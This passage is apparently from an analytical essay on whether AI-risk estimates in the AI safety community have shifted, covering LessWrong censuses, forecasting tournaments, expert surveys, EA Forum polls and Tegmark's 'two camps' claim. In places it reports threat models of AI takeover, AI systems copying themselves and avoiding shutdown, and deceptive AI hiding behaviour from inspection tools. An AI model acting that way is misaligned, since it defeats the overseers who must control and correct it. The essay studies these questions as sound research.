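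*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) collected answers after the 2025 agents arrived, but no results appear to have been published. It invited readers to take part until at least 7 January 2026, and Screwtape planned to publish an analysis later that month. Screwtape had based the draft on the 2024 questions, so the survey probably kept its question about catastrophe. Answers to that question would be the best single addition to this series, though they would predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

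### A catastrophe from any cause

The census question doesn't mention AI. A pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid would also count if it killed more than 90 percent of people. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 censuses had no probability question about which kind of catastrophe was most likely, so the AI share of the 30 or 35 percent is unknown.

A flat total could hide a change in that share. Suppose a reader puts the risk from AI at 20 percent and the risk from everything else at 15 percent, and treats the two as independent. The combined risk is 1 − 0.80 × 0.85, or 32 percent. If the AI estimate rises to 30 percent while the other falls to 3 percent, the combined risk is still 32 percent. A shift that large would mean readers had stopped worrying about nearly everything except AI within two years, which isn't very plausible, but a smaller shift between the two could easily have happened.

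The death toll is also an awkward threshold for AI because it excludes permanent disempowerment that most people survive, but includes a disaster that kills 95 percent of people and leaves the rest to rebuild. The census figures are therefore an upper limit on the risk of mass death from AI before 2100, but not of disempowerment.

At the 2026 summit, attendees gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by the same date. LessWrong readers in 2024 gave a median of 30 percent and a mean of 39 percent. The two outcomes overlap only partly, so these figures don't establish that the readers were more pessimistic. The estimates are still notably close, given that the census respondents were mostly amateurs and the summit attendees were invited professionals. In 2024, 47 percent of census respondents didn't consider themselves members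 of the AI alignment community even to a small degree, and 24 percent gave an unqualified yes.

### Whether the respondents are the same people

In 2022, 25 percent of respondents said they had taken an earlier census. The share was 31 percent in 2023 and 52 percent in 2024. Most of the 2023 respondents can't have taken part in 2022, because the census had 558 respondents in 2023 and only 186 the year before. Comparing these two years therefore mainly means comparing different people. The average could stay the same even if returning respondents changed their minds, because newcomers' answers could offset the change.

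In 2023 Screwtape asked podcasters and others with an audience among LessWrong readers to advertise the census at different times, and tracked daily responses. Announcements on two podcasts on 11 December produced a higher daily peak than LessWrong's front-page banner did on 28 December, but the banner's effect lasted longer and the totals were similar. About 76 percent of respondents said they found the link on LessWrong, and 17 percent on the chat service Discord. In 2024 Screwtape had a busy December and promoted the census less, and turnout halved. The reduced promotion probably explains why veterans made up more of the 2024 sample, since people who already knew the census needed less persuading.

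Screwtape also defines the target group broadly. The 2023 invitation included people who rarely visit LessWrong but read related blogs or enjoy Yudkowsky's fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which has brought more respondents to the site than any other source. The 2025 invitation included people who consider themselves adjacent to the community, partly because they make a useful comparison group for tests of reasoning.

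Despite this turnover, the three samples look alike in several ways that might affect views on AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median years in the community | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Had read nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays | 40% | 38% | 41% |
| Worked in or studied AI | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Had written a post that reached the front page | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Had taken an earlier census | 25% | 31% | 52% |

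This makes it less likely that a change in the sample cancelled out a large change of opinion, but it doesn't make the samples representative. Screwtape didn't believe that 27 percent of LessWrong users had written a front-page post, and concluded that active contributors were much more likely to take the census than ordinary readers.

Earlier censuses may also have drawn an unrepresentative sample of readers, though the bias isn't always in the same direction. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander could confirm only that 519 of his 1,090 respondents posted on the site, because 165 reported having no karma and 406 skipped the question. Most results were within one or two percent of those from 2009, although the sample had grown more than sixfold, and he took this as a sign that the census was picking up the community's prevailing views. But a reader replied that a larger sample would be no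 improvement if the readership had grown in proportion. Results would also be stable if the same unrepresentative group of readers volunteered each time.

In 2023 Screwtape also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong became "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over the previous three years. The median answer was 7, but a fifth of respondents answered 4 or lower. "AI content" was a common answer both for the best thing about LessWrong and for the worst. Screwtape reads few of the AI posts. Readers who also skip most of them may have left, while others may have arrived because of AI. Both changes would tend to raise the average estimate of AI risk without anyone becoming more worried. Since the average for catastrophe didn't rise between 2022 and 2024, either this effect was small by then or something else offset it.

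The length of the questionnaire has probably mattered less. Screwtape cut the 2024 version to about two-thirds the length of the 2023 one, which many respondents had rated as too long. In each of the three censuses, between 85 and 88 percent of respondents answered the catastrophe question, so the answers did not come only from the most patient respondents.

Comparing the same people's answers across years would avoid most of these difficulties. Respondents can enter a private key that lets Screwtape match some of their answers, and 140 of the 2024 respondents had taken at least one earlier census. Even 60 or 70 matched pairs would show whether individuals had raised or lowered their estimates, which a comparison of averages cannot show. Screwtape kept the key mainly to find out whether exposure to LessWrong makes people more rational, and doesn't appear to have published a matched comparison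 for the catastrophe question.

### The EA Survey's ratings of AI as a cause

Rethink Priorities runs a recurring survey of effective altruists that is larger than the recent LessWrong censuses. In the cause prioritisation part of its *EA Survey 2024*, respondents rated how much priority the community should give to AI risk, global poverty, animal welfare and other causes. These ratings can't substitute for repeated risk estimates. A person might lower their probability of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent and still rate AI higher because they had become convinced that extra money and staff would now do more good. Another might decide that catastrophe was almost certain and rate AI lower because they thought nothing could prevent it.

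The ratings also depend on who answers. In 2024, AE Studio reported that effective altruists were less keen on AI risk than they believed one another to be, and noted that nearly all of its respondents were highly engaged in the movement. A member of the EA Survey team replied that engagement couldn't explain the result. AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities both for the more than 500 EA Survey respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations and for the more than 800 who worked directly on one of the movement's causes.

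Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. By one reader's count, about 40 percent fewer people took the EA Survey in 2024 than in 2022. The same reader noticed that the centre-left share of respondents had risen slightly even though their number had fallen by about 300. Support for AI work among respondents could rise in the same way if the people who cared least about it were the most likely to stop taking the survey.

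## Concerned experts in structured forecasting exercises

In structured forecasting exercises, the same people give a probability before and after weeks of study and argument, so a change in the group's average can't come from a change in respondents, as it can in the LessWrong census. Two such exercises, in 2022 and 2023, included people from the concerned community. In 2023, eleven concerned experts lowered their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25 to 20 percent over two months, but mostly for reasons other than the arguments they heard.

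### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields estimated risks to humanity alongside superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly in world politics and a year or two ahead.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 and a 12 percent chance of it causing a catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 and 2.13 percent. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

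The experts' 3 percent estimate comes from a broader group than the concerned community. The tournament's specialists included existential-risk researchers from think tanks, but also well-published AI researchers and graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. The estimate is also for extinction, a narrower outcome than most surveys of the community have used.

Some commentators suspected that the debate had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant admitted spending so much time on LessWrong that they had forgotten some smart people considered recent AI advances mostly hype, and had been unprepared to argue with people who held that view.

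### Eleven concerned experts and eleven sceptics

The institute ran a second exercise from 1 April to 31 May 2023, designed partly to test these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they disagree and what evidence would bring their views closer.

Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first concerned participants. The organisers then searched more widely for respected safety researchers and for generalists who knew a lot about AI. They wanted people who were likely to put the risk above 10 percent and could explain why. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. The initial gap between the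 groups therefore resulted from how the organisers chose participants, and the project could test only whether it would shrink.

Participants debated on a private forum and had a one-to-one video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise and the median concerned expert spent 31. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk and three question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned experts had no similar reading or sessions on the case for scepticism, so the exercise was a weaker test of whether they could be persuaded than of whether the sceptics could.

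| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned experts, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned experts, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned experts, range | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |

Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates, five kept them, and none raised them. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs. The sceptics' mean estimate fell, while their median rose.

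The mean estimate of the eleven concerned experts fell by 4.6 points, a combined drop of about 51 points. Three people who cited the political response to AI account for 38 of those points. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because public attitudes had shifted and a slowdown of AI research looked more likely. Another went from 25 to 20 percent because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21 to 18 percent after thinking harder about regulation, which they had largely left out of their original estimate.

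Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The third had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell outside the project's definition of that term, and so may not have become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without debating, so these explanations are the only way to separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the news.

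### Takeovers that didn't count

For this project, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year, about a hundredth of its size in 2022. A permanent takeover by AI systems that left ten million people alive in a functioning economy would not count.

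The focus on extinction probably excludes much of what the concerned community fears. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, guesses that only about one in four AI takeovers would lead to extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong objected to the focus for this reason. The reader's views were similar to the concerned group's, but the reader thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The 20 percent from 2023 therefore can't be compared directly with the 25 percent from the 2026 summit, whose question included permanent disempowerment. The 2023 group would presumably have given a higher answer to the summit's question.

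Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32 percent among the concerned experts and 1 percent among the sceptics. The sceptics thought mass death was much more likely than existential catastrophe, because people in remote places are hard to kill, an AI system might have no reason to hunt them down, and societies would fight back. One sceptic put mass death at 1.5 percent and existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent, counting AI-designed viruses and nuclear wars that AI had helped cause as well as AI systems acting alone. The 31-point gap between the medians means the two groups disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

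Their estimates were closer for a broader set of outcomes over a longer period. These outcomes were AI or its misuse causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

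(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100 because each is a separate median.)

The totals over a thousand years, 40 and 30 percent, are close, but they are weak evidence that the two groups agree. The sceptics' total depends largely on distant centuries, and nobody has a record of forecasting that far ahead. Many participants stressed how little confidence they had in such predictions. The total is better evidence that the sceptics didn't regard AI as harmless. Several described themselves as concerned about the risk, and one said that a 1 percent chance would be high.

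### Why the arguments changed so little

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, and nearly all of their disagreement was about what would happen next. The median concerned expert gave an 88 percent chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 90 percent. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough risk of catastrophe, if such AI arrives, of about 23 percent for the concerned experts and 0.13 percent for the sceptics.

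The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, because they expected that companies would need years to put the technology to use, robots would lag behind software, and a long tail of important tasks would still need people. The concerned experts' median was 2045, because they expected AI to speed up its own development and thought it could act in the world through people and computer networks without waiting for robots.

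They also disagreed about what goals AI systems would have. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would serve few of the countless goals an AI system could have. The concerned experts answered that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, an idea called instrumental convergence. Humans might then die because they were in the way or because an AI system used up what they needed to live. The sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see such behaviour in real systems before giving the argument much weight.

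One concerned participant traced much of the dispute to which outcome each side treated as the default. An outcome that requires five things to happen, each with a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The sceptics tended to reason this way about extinction, which made it look very unlikely, while the concerned experts tended to reason this way about survival, which made extinction look likely. More careful multiplication can't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which outcome needs the long list of conditions.

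The two sides also reasoned from different historical precedents. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned experts pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's case well. They call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the problem in one part of their report and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics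 had apparently overlooked the argument that most directly opposed their own, or at least not thought it worth listing.

Readers also argued about what the sceptics' lack of movement showed. One commenter thought that if a complicated argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, its supporters should trust it less. A participant replied that the organisers had picked these people because they disagreed. One of the two specialists in the sceptical group thought the result still carried some information, since the sceptics could have started low and moved up by a few points once they saw flaws in their early thinking. That is fair, but it also applies to the concerned experts, who faced many hours of opposition from capable people too. At most a small part of the fall in their average came from the sceptics' arguments.

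### What participants said would change their minds

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for events before 2030 that might change someone's estimate, and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated the probability of each event, and of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated each person's implied estimate of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. These answers are the closest the project came to measuring how the concerned experts would respond to more capable AI.

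| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes academic articles and popular apps by itself | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 30% | 21% |
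| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% |

All figures are medians for the concerned group, so the columns don't fit together exactly. Even so, several impressive achievements would hardly have changed the typical estimate. The concerned experts thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, but their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was slightly lower if it did. Like the summit attendees, they already expected very powerful AI this century, so based on their answers, one would expect flat survey results during a period of rapid progress.

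The concerned experts would have changed their estimates much more if alignment researchers they trusted had changed their minds. The question named five researchers, including Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Rohin Shah. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating such a change as a sign of important new evidence, rather than copying their peers. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the same question wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. They cared more about whether other superforecasters became worried.

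The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned expert gave this a 25 percent chance by the end of 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1 percent. For the concerned expert and sceptic whose result as a pair was typical, learning the answer would be expected to narrow their 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points, mostly because the concerned expert would lower their estimate if evaluators found no such abilities.

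Most of the sceptics could not consistently have expected their estimates to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can consistently give at most a 10 percent chance to later raising it to 1 percent, because a higher chance would by itself put today's estimate above 0.1 percent.

The concerned experts disagreed about whether such a finding would be bad news. Five would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points. One would have lowered theirs from 60 to 3 percent, reasoning that testers would be unlikely to try this with a dangerous system, so a successful demonstration would probably mean that the system was aligned.

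Their answers about economic growth were just as divided. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, which would probably require very powerful AI. Six concerned experts thought such growth would indicate lower risk, and five thought it would indicate higher risk. One would raise their estimate of the risk to 60 percent if it happened and lower it to 14 percent if it didn't, because AI that useful would also be powerful enough to do great harm. Another would go to 1 percent if it happened and 20 percent if it didn't, because the question counted only production under human control, so the growth would show that people could control powerful AI. The chances they assigned to such growth imply that these two started at about 30 and 10 percent, so the growth would widen the gap between them from about 20 points to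 59.

Participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned experts often predicted that particular new policies would make little difference to their estimates, but political attention to AI then caused most of the fall in their average estimate. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about a question. They estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Their median estimate was 37 percent after about ten minutes of thought, but 17 percent when they later spent about an hour on the question, with individual answers ranging from 6 to 90 percent.

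### Why new models are a separate question

Neither exercise can show how participants reacted to the language models that made AI risk a public issue. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The adversarial collaboration began about two weeks after GPT-4's release, so participants may already have revised their estimates in response to it before the project first recorded them.

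By May, after GPT-4's release, politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously, which made three of the concerned experts more hopeful. A new model can therefore raise estimates by showing that AI is advancing quickly and lower them by prompting people to take the risk seriously. The project captured some of the lowering effect but none of the raising effect, so the five-point fall in its median estimate is a poor guide to GPT-4's overall effect.

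A reader of *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 80,000 Hours' interview about the tournament, complained that the data were outdated and preferred the 16.2 percent figure from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The complaint about dates is reasonable, but the survey's figure is a mean for a broader outcome, while the tournament's 3 percent is a median for extinction alone.

Later events may have given the tournament's participants reason to revisit their forecasts. The median expert had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to a secondhand account in You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated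 near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that later occurred. These errors don't show that participants were wrong about the risk of extinction, or that they have since changed their estimates of it.

To measure reactions to new models, researchers would have to question the same people before and after each release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which comes closer to this design but covers AI experts in general rather than the concerned community. In the panel's early results, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of panellists would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched events. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two claims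 differ because a panellist could be sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose that scenario and still think it almost certainly wrong.

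## Whether views have moved apart

In the 2023 forecasting exercise, some concerned experts said they would raise their estimates after events that would lead others to lower theirs. If people react to the same news in opposite ways, their views can move apart while the median stays the same. Some members of the AI safety community believe it has already split into camps, mainly over policy, but there is no good evidence that estimates of catastrophe differ more now than in 2021.

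### Three kinds of fragmentation

People who call a community fragmented may mean that individual estimates have spread out, that they have clustered around two or more values, or that estimates at different organisations have moved further apart. The table gives invented estimates, in percent, for eight people at two organisations.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B | Median of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
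| At the start | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 15, 20, 30, 35 | 25 |
| Answers spread out | 5, 20, 30, 90 | 10, 15, 50, 70 | 25 |
| Answers gather around two values | 5, 5, 45, 45 | 5, 5, 45, 45 | 25 |
| Organisations move apart | 10, 15, 20, 20 | 30, 30, 35, 40 | 25 |

The gap between the two organisations' averages has grown from zero to 17.5 points, but the list of eight answers is the same as at the start. A survey that didn't record employers would therefore show no change.

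Respondents can split into camps even as the spread of their answers shrinks. For example, a set of answers scattered from 5 to 90 percent can have a standard deviation of 29 points, while answers split evenly between 5 and 45 percent have a standard deviation of 20. Readers therefore can't rule out a split when a survey report gives only a median and a standard deviation.

### Two views of AI among experts

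Severin Field, a fellow at ERA, an AI safety programme in Cambridge, looked for groupings of this kind in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in the ERA fellowship.

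The paper's respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Despite its title, the paper reports no P(doom) figures from them. Field found that people who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a badly behaved AI. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

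These are clusters of beliefs, which are weaker evidence of separate camps than clusters of people would be. Beliefs can go together without people dividing into two groups, just as height and weight do. On a five-point scale, the standard deviation would be 2 if half the respondents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, and about 1.4 if they were spread evenly over the five options. The largest in Field's survey was 1.32, so most respondents can't have been split evenly between the two extremes, though a milder split between "agree" and "disagree" is still possible.

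Very few respondents clearly belonged to the concerned community. Field reports that 9.3 percent were AI safety researchers. The career percentages are consistent with 86 answers in total, which would make eight safety researchers, but the group's average ratings are consistent with seven. Most of these researchers came from the ERA fellowship. Some of the academics may also have been worried about AI catastrophe, but Field's categories don't identify them.

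The safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether this large gap between professions is growing. It also provides little evidence about divisions within the concerned community, because the seven or eight safety researchers, mostly from one programme, are too few to split into smaller groups.

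Field also found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. Among respondents who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

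The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that view. The seven safety researchers also affect the comparison, since they know the terms and are professionally concerned about the risks. Their average response to the statement that people could always turn AI off was 1.29, so none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, excluding them would raise agreement among respondents who knew about it from 15 percent to a little over 20 percent. People may also learn the terms because they are already worried.

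Field had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, before rating the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Reading one short passage is a weak test of whether more knowledge would change people's minds. Still, AI Impacts found in its much larger 2023 survey that researchers who had thought little about the subject had the same median risk estimate as everyone else.

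### The polls on alignment controversies

Two rounds of polls on the EA Forum in 2026 came closer to measuring disagreement within the community. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran both. The first round opened on 16 June with Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026). The statements covered questions such as whether aligning AI with humans would prevent moral catastrophes for animals or digital minds, and whether competition among many powerful actors would destroy more than 90 percent of the future's value. None of the statements was about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

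The first round of the poll could hide disagreement about alignment, because an optimist and a pessimist could give the same answer. One statement was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, commented that this was the wrong question because he expected no current approach to work. Brazilek replied that "disagree" was meant to cover both people who thought a new approach was needed and people who thought later training would be enough.

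The second round, a month later, had 15 statements. A panel of 14 researchers had already answered 14 of them privately. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 votes from forum users, an average of about 96 per statement. Users voted on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Several statements were about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

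| Statement | Forum users | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems should have compassion as one of their characteristics | 89% agreed; mean +2.4 | Not included |
| Deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings | 84% agreed | Mean +0.4 |
| Extra work on s-risks from AI is more important than extra work on existential risks | Mean −1.2 | Mean +1.2 |
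| Work on s-risks from AI is on track | 3 of 73 agreed; mean −2.0 | Leaned towards disagreeing |
| The AI safety community neglects non-human suffering | Most divided answers | Divided in its written comments |

Forum users disagreed most about whether the community neglects non-human suffering. CaML describes "two opposing camps" in the votes, which is the best published evidence of answers clustering around two values. The standard deviation of 3.1 would not have been enough to show this, because votes spread evenly over eleven positions would have given √10, or about 3.2.

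Even these camps may partly result from the wording. CaML suggests that people who agreed meant animals get too little attention relative to the moral stakes, while people who disagreed meant animals get more attention in AI safety than among the general public. Someone could consistently believe both. Elsewhere in the second round, one voter read a statement about the dangers of giving AI specific values as being about whether aligned AI would turn out better than unaligned AI. Another reader thought their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

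Forum users and the panel probably differed on s-risks because of CaML's choice of panellists, rather than because the community disagrees with its experts. Howie Lempel, a forum user, counted about five of the 14 panellists who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more who focused on suffering. He doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on these subjects. CaML accepted the criticism. The two rounds used different statements, so they don't show whether disagreement grew between June and July.

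### Two camps or two plans

The best-known claim that the community has divided is about policy. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025) that people in AI safety had "increasingly split into two camps" in recent years. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, for example because of competition with China, and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it, because people might lose control of it or die. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, and Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

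Tegmark's main evidence was two public statements. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many people in Camp B, had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 Tegmark's institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wanted it and there was scientific agreement that it would be safe. He invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign, but none did.

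But the second statement asked for much more than the first. Many of the people who signed only the first might also have refused to sign the second in 2023, so the different lists of signatories don't show that anyone's views have changed. One reply to Tegmark similarly described the two statements as the end of an alliance between people who had always wanted different things.

A refusal to sign is also weak evidence of how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. One commenter had signed the 2023 statement and liked the safety condition in the new one, but objected to making the decision depend on public opinion. Another, who appears to work at OpenAI, thought the statement was too vague and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Tegmark mentioned an employee of a top AI company who agreed with the statement but was afraid that signing would damage their career.

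Several readers disliked being told to choose a side. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, thought Tegmark had identified a real distinction but worried that the title would make the groups more real. Another reader favoured trying for global coordination while also investing in safety in case the race continues, and was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand this position. A third proposed adding a group that wants to fund both approaches because it is unsure which will work. This led to an argument about whether such a group exists. One commenter called it fake because hardly anyone who claimed to be in the middle acted that way, but another doubted that even most of them failed to do so. Nobody had figures for how many people are in the middle, which are needed to judge whether there are two camps.

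In *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an author pessimistic about alignment argued that the disagreement was about two compatible plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race can't be stopped. Risk estimates affect which plan people work on, since those who expect a race to end in disaster tend to choose Plan 1 and those who think a modest safety effort might be enough tend to choose Plan 2. But someone hopeful about Plan 2 could still support Plan 1, especially as the author thought Plan 1 received far less funding. The author saw a spectrum of views, with some clustering because people befriend and work with those who agree with them, and feared that asking people to pick a side would increase the clustering.

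This seems a better description than Tegmark's. A person who puts the risk at 50 percent may still join an AI company because they think nothing can stop the race, and a person who puts it at 10 percent may want a prohibition because they consider 10 percent far too high. A person's camp is therefore a poor guide to their estimate. The sizes of the camps are also unclear. A user who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the EA Forum concluded with dismay that most of effective altruism was in Camp A, but this was the user's impression of where the movement's money and influence lay.

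### Disagreement was already wide in 2021

Estimates do not appear to have moved far apart in recent years, since the early surveys show no more agreement than the later ones. Answers ranged from 2 percent to more than 95 percent in Bensinger's 2021 survey, where MIRI staff were already far more pessimistic than other respondents. They ranged from 5 to 95 percent at the 2026 summit, which had more respondents and so should have been more likely to produce extreme answers.

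The LessWrong census is a better test of whether views have moved apart because its question changed less. The middle half of the answers spanned 58 percentage points in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 55 in 2024. The question covers catastrophes from any cause, but the answers show no sign of growing disagreement in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

Individual estimates have moved in both directions. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum user says their estimate rose over about a year, partly because AI agents improved but mostly because they gave more weight to their own reasoning. *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a drop from 5 percent to 1 percent. Two accounts from people who chose to write about changing their minds can't show whether such changes are widening disagreement in the community or cancelling out.

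Tegmark could still be right about policy. A ban on superintelligence had little prospect of happening in 2021, so people who would have disagreed about one had less reason to find out. Most alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey wanted at least a dramatic slowdown, but a large minority didn't. People can come to disagree much more bitterly about what to do without changing their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

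Nobody appears to have asked the same subgroups the same question more than once. No survey since Bensinger's shows whether estimates at MIRI and OpenAI have moved closer together or further apart. Nobody has collected separate estimates from each of Tegmark's camps.

Even a repeated survey would need many more people than the five from MIRI who identified themselves in 2021. Suppose 20 people at each of two organisations answer in one year, a different 20 at each answer five years later, and the standard deviation is always 25 points. The typical chance error in the change of the gap between the two averages is

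√(4 × 25²/20) ≈ 11 points,

so the gap would have to widen by more than 20 points before anyone could be confident that it had widened at all. If the same people answered both times and the correlation between their old and new answers was 0.8, the error would fall to

√(4 × 25² × (1 − 0.8)/20) = 5 points.

Staff turnover would make this hard to arrange, but following people after they change jobs would also show whether organisations shape their employees' views or attract people who already hold them.

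### The objection to P(doom)

Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent pessimists, thinks people should stop exchanging P(doom) figures, which he says now work socially like astrological signs. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (Raemon, 2025) reproduces his argument from X. He wants estimates that depend on what people do about the danger. He also thinks that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how the world works, and that most people lack the forecasting practice to give a meaningful figure. He adds that forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort it.

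His point about identical numbers matters most for measuring fragmentation. Suppose one person gives a 95 percent chance that the race continues, and puts the risk at 30 percent if it does and 10 percent if it stops. Another gives only a 30 percent chance that the race continues, but puts the risk at 90 percent if it does and 3 percent if it stops. Their overall estimates are

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.29

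and

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.03 ≈ 0.29.

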